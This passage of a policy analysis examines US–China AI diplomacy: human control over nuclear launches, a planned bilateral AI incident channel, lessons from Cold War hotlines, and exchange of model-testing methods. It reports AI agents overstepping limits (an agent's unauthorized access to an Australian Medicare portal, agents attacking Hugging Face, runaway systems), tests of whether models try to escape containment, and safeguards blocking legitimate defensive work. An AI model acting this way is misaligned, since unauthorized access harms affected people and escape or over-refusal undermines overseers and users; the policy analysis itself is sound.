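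Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there. He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He called the statement nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that prevent mistakes and miscalculation, and distinguished it from arms control, which concerns how many weapons each side has and where it deploys them.

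A public principle may also matter inside each government. An officer or contractor who proposed automating a launch decision would have to argue against something their president had affirmed. Nobody has shown that the principle has changed a decision in either country, and it would be difficult to show. But there is some evidence that the idea has lasted. Sullivan had no assurance that Trump would keep to the Lima statement, and two years later Trump's Treasury secretary presented a broader version of it as a major achievement. His reported remarks do not mention Lima, however.

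The Lima statement has a weaker record as a starting point for further talks. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, noted at the time that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow, and there has been no known public follow-up on AI in nuclear command. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed up to a declaration that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters reported that it gives no timetable. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, welcomed the declaration's reaffirmation that nuclear war must never be fought, but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

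Human control should be an easier subject for China than most nuclear questions. A Chinese expert quoted by Shen and Wang calls three-way nuclear negotiations unfair at this stage because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. That objection is about the number of warheads, and a country can keep a human in charge of a launch with an arsenal of any size. The militaries also had channels for raising the subject in 2024. The White House readout from Lima lists defence policy talks and contacts between regional commanders that had resumed over the previous year.

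Based on the four cases, each side could say whether it thinks human control extends to warning systems, whether it rejects automatic retaliation, and whether it would keep AI-directed weapons away from the other's nuclear command. The answers would be hard to verify and would reveal something about how each country runs its nuclear forces, which may be one reason neither has given them publicly. But officers who had to answer would at least need to work out what their government meant by human control in Lima.

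## Incident alerts and the exchange of testing methods

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for AI. Each government announced it in a single sentence, and neither has published the terms. Unlike affirming a principle such as human control, which requires no further action, running a channel takes continuing work, because people have to send and read messages, possibly in the middle of the night.

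### From proposal to promise

On 20 September, after meeting He Lifeng in New York, Bessent disclosed to reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The officials in New York had also discussed early warnings of potential threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Five days later the White House announced an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints this beside China's text, which differs only in using "AI" instead of "SI". In his speech of 10 November, Bessent called the arrangement a direct channel for the two countries to alert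 each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

These descriptions cover different events. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security. The joint wording has no such limit, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents. If an agent shut down one hospital's records, the incident might be serious without threatening national security. The two sides may also have different kinds of failure in mind. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) linked the hotline to runaway agents, while Xi spoke at the White House of guarding against "misuse or malicious use", which means harm by people.

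Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, suggests an immediate reason for the agreement. In spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York meeting. Neither government has connected the incident to the agreement, so the only evidence of a link is the timing.

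The two governments have agreed to set up a channel between them for AI incidents. They have not said who will staff it, what triggers an alert, what an alert must contain, or what the receiver must do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the trigger and content of alerts were unspecified when the White House made its announcement. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November does not mention the channel, and neither side has announced that it is open.

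### Where an alert can fail

An alert is useful only if a company notices that something has gone wrong, its government finds out, officials judge the event serious, they send a message, and the other government believes it and acts on it. Suppose each of these five stages succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only about a third of serious incidents would then produce a useful alert (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is invented, but the example shows that a good telephone line would achieve little by itself.

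Detection is easiest when a model runs on its developer's own computers, where the developer can inspect the records. It is much harder with open-source models, because others can run them on computers the developer cannot monitor. Many Chinese models are open source, so even willing developers would often have nothing to report.

A company that notices an incident may wait before telling its government, because the first facts are usually uncertain and a report can bring lawsuits or new rules. Lim and Kok call private-sector involvement a key missing element of the proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for fast, shared incident reporting, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the same meeting, Amodei suggested starting with small agreements, then building ways to verify them, and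 only then creating a global alert system, whereas Trump and Xi have started with alerts.

It is hard to judge which incidents are serious enough to report. Huxiu reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control by August 2026. July alone had 306, or about ten a day, which is far too many to pass on. If each government sets its own threshold, either can stay silent without breaking the agreement, but if one sets it for both, the other will object. Huxiu reports that China wants reciprocity on this point. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends agreed classes of incident, named contacts and emergency procedures. A useful first class would be events that the other side could mistake for an attack, because the sender has its own reason to report those.

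Sending an alert requires an office with the authority to do it. Bessent leads for the United States, but the Treasury does not run the country's cyber defences, and intelligence agencies would want to check the alert's wording first. China has not named a recipient. According to the Asia Society, the 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration mainly because of how it was staffed. Permanent officials would therefore be a better choice than a few appointees.

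The hardest part of sending an alert may be getting the other government to believe it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack would have a strong reason to blame a runaway agent, so a denial alone proves little. A more convincing alert would include details that the receiver could check against its own records, such as the time of the intrusion and the systems affected. But those details might also reveal how the model works, or how well the sender can see into the receiver's networks. The receiver also has to warn the operators of the threatened hospital or power grid. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called for secure channels that include such operators as well as governments.

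### What the older channels show

The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 was meant to speed up the delivery of messages. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington handed its messages to a telegraph runner and hoped he would go straight to the office. The hotline replaced the runner with a direct link for written messages. In the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to investigate an attack on a US ship, the *Liberty*, and had no other purpose. An AI alert would often serve the same purpose of explaining a visible action before the other side misreads it. Johnson knew what his own planes were doing, but a president might know less about a runaway AI agent than the company that built it, and a faster line would not provide the missing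 information.

The United States and the Soviet Union took another eight years to agree on when they had to notify each other. Under the 1971 accidents agreement, each had to report at once any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Each side had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create the same danger. The agreement is the closest precedent for the notification rules that the AI channel lacks, and Ruhl proposes an AI version. His version could also require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. That requirement would be harder to agree on because it would disclose plans as well as accidents.

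Unlike AI systems, the weapons covered by the 1971 agreement all belonged to states, and nobody could overlook a detonation, whereas an AI incident can go unnoticed. The agreement also left out civilian reactors, so it did not apply when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and Moscow stayed silent until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. An AI agreement that defines "incident" narrowly could have a similar gap.

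China and the United States have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a defence hotline since 2008. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts despite the first hotline. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

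The equipment worked in 2023, but China chose not to use it. This is strong evidence that Beijing sees a crisis call as a political act, which it can withhold to show displeasure. It is weaker evidence about AI alerts, because the United States had just destroyed a Chinese aircraft and China may have thought it had nothing to gain by talking. In 2020, when Chinese officers feared a surprise American attack, China reportedly took a call on the defence line from General Mark Milley, the top US officer, who promised to call his counterpart before any attack. Ruhl cautions that governments classify most such exchanges and that nobody can rerun a crisis without the line, so these cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

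Austin could only get through if someone answered his call, but a written alert can arrive even when the other government is too angry to talk. That favours having a staffed office exchange short written notices rather than relying on a call between ministers.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose developing the channel into a more regular dialogue, modeled on the talks on safety at sea that the two militaries hold under a maritime agreement. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents together. Regular meetings would give them a chance to get to know their counterparts before a crisis.

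Godek and Elmgren would leave physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone that loses contact and strays, to existing defence channels. The governments have not said whether they agree. In September they promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but it is unclear which channel would have carried news of the cargo ship.

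### Who would alert whom

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The US–China channel would have had no obvious role, because the victim was a third country. OpenAI or the US government should have alerted the Australian government. If a close US ally waited about three months to find out, the Chinese government can't expect to hear about an incident sooner.

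If the portal had belonged to a Chinese health agency, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American company's agent and wondered whether Washington had ordered it, the misreading Xiao Qian warned about. The channel could do the most good in such a case, because the United States would want China to know that the agent was acting without orders and that OpenAI had stopped it. But the United States would have to admit that a leading American company had lost control of an agent, and China, in replying, might have to confirm which of its systems the agent had reached. A similar breach also might not count as "serious", since Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the real one minor.

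In the October PHP case, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. No runaway agent was involved. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes.

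Websites in both countries were at risk, so either government could have had a reason to warn the other. But telling a rival about a flaw before the fix is ready gives its hackers a chance to exploit it. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws its agencies find or keep them for intelligence use. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Each side can therefore suspect that the other would exploit a warning or hold one back. The software's maintainers have to publish the fix for everyone anyway, and they can manage the timing better than two governments could. A government alert would make more sense when the fix is released, to get operators to install it quickly.

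If criminals stole a copy of an American frontier model, they could remove its safeguards and use it against banks in Shanghai as easily as in New York. Washington would have a reason to warn Beijing, but also a strong reason not to, because Chinese intelligence might try to get the copy for itself. Relations on this subject are already poor. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, and that China called the accusation groundless.

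A cautious US alert about a stolen AI model could describe the kinds of attack to expect without naming the model or saying where the copy might be. This would keep those details secret but give China less reason to believe the alert. If the thieves were in China, Beijing would have to decide whether to ask for American help, knowing that American investigators would learn about its networks and police work. A theft from a Chinese company would matter less if anyone could already download the model.

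### What testers could share

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would involve the same conflict between sharing useful information and revealing sensitive information, but the governments would have more time to decide what to share. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares tests of AI models before release to crash tests for cars. A tester might check whether a model can help someone plan a biological attack, or whether it tries to escape a closed test environment.

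It is safer to share how to look for a danger than what the testers found.

| What one side could share | What the other would gain | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and a scale of severity | Alerts that mean the same thing to both | One side's definitions become the standard |
| General test procedures: how to isolate a model, how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide | Fewer dangerous models that pass by mistake | Some help in measuring and improving a rival's models |
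| Summary results | Knowledge of which dangerous abilities exist | Shows how far ahead or behind a company is |
| Test questions and answers on biology or hacking | Tests that it can run at once | Spreads dangerous knowledge; developers can train a model to pass |
| Methods that defeated a model's safeguards | A realistic view of the worst case | Helps attackers use models already on the market |

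The first two rows are the natural place to begin. A weak test can be worse than none. A model that fails a task once may succeed on the fiftieth attempt or with better tools, so a developer who stopped after one attempt would release it with false confidence. Over one year, only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release, according to Concordia AI figures that the Jewish World Review cites.

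The objection to exchanging testing methods is again that testing overlaps with development. A developer can use techniques for drawing out a model's full ability to make a better product, and a good test gives engineers a target. This is a reason to withhold the most effective techniques, but it applies only weakly to general procedures, many of which Western companies and institutes already publish. The two sides can also discuss general procedures without giving each other access to a model, which removes the easiest opportunity for copying.

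China also has reason to be cautious, because results showing that a Chinese model is dangerous could help Washington justify restricting it. American officials were already considering such restrictions in July.

Supporters of talks disagree about where an exchange should lead. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that starts with information sharing that requires little from either side and moves on to real technical and political cooperation. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts crisis channels and discussion of shared concerns, but warns against a drift towards enforceable limits, which R Street thinks would let other countries catch up. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. R Street therefore fears the gradual progress that ChinaTalk hopes for. Shared tests would make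 a limit easier to write, but either government could exchange procedures and still stop before agreeing to any limit.

The two countries could share some findings with little risk to either side. Clement Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Roytburg reports that the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model. Testers in both countries could compare how often safeguards block legitimate defenders without explaining how to bypass the safeguards.

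The two governments could also practise on an invented incident, as Xiao Qian's proposal for scenario exercises would allow. Each side would explain how it would test for the ability involved and at what point it would send an alert. They could find out whether they meant the same thing by "serious" without disclosing a real test result or admitting to a real accident.
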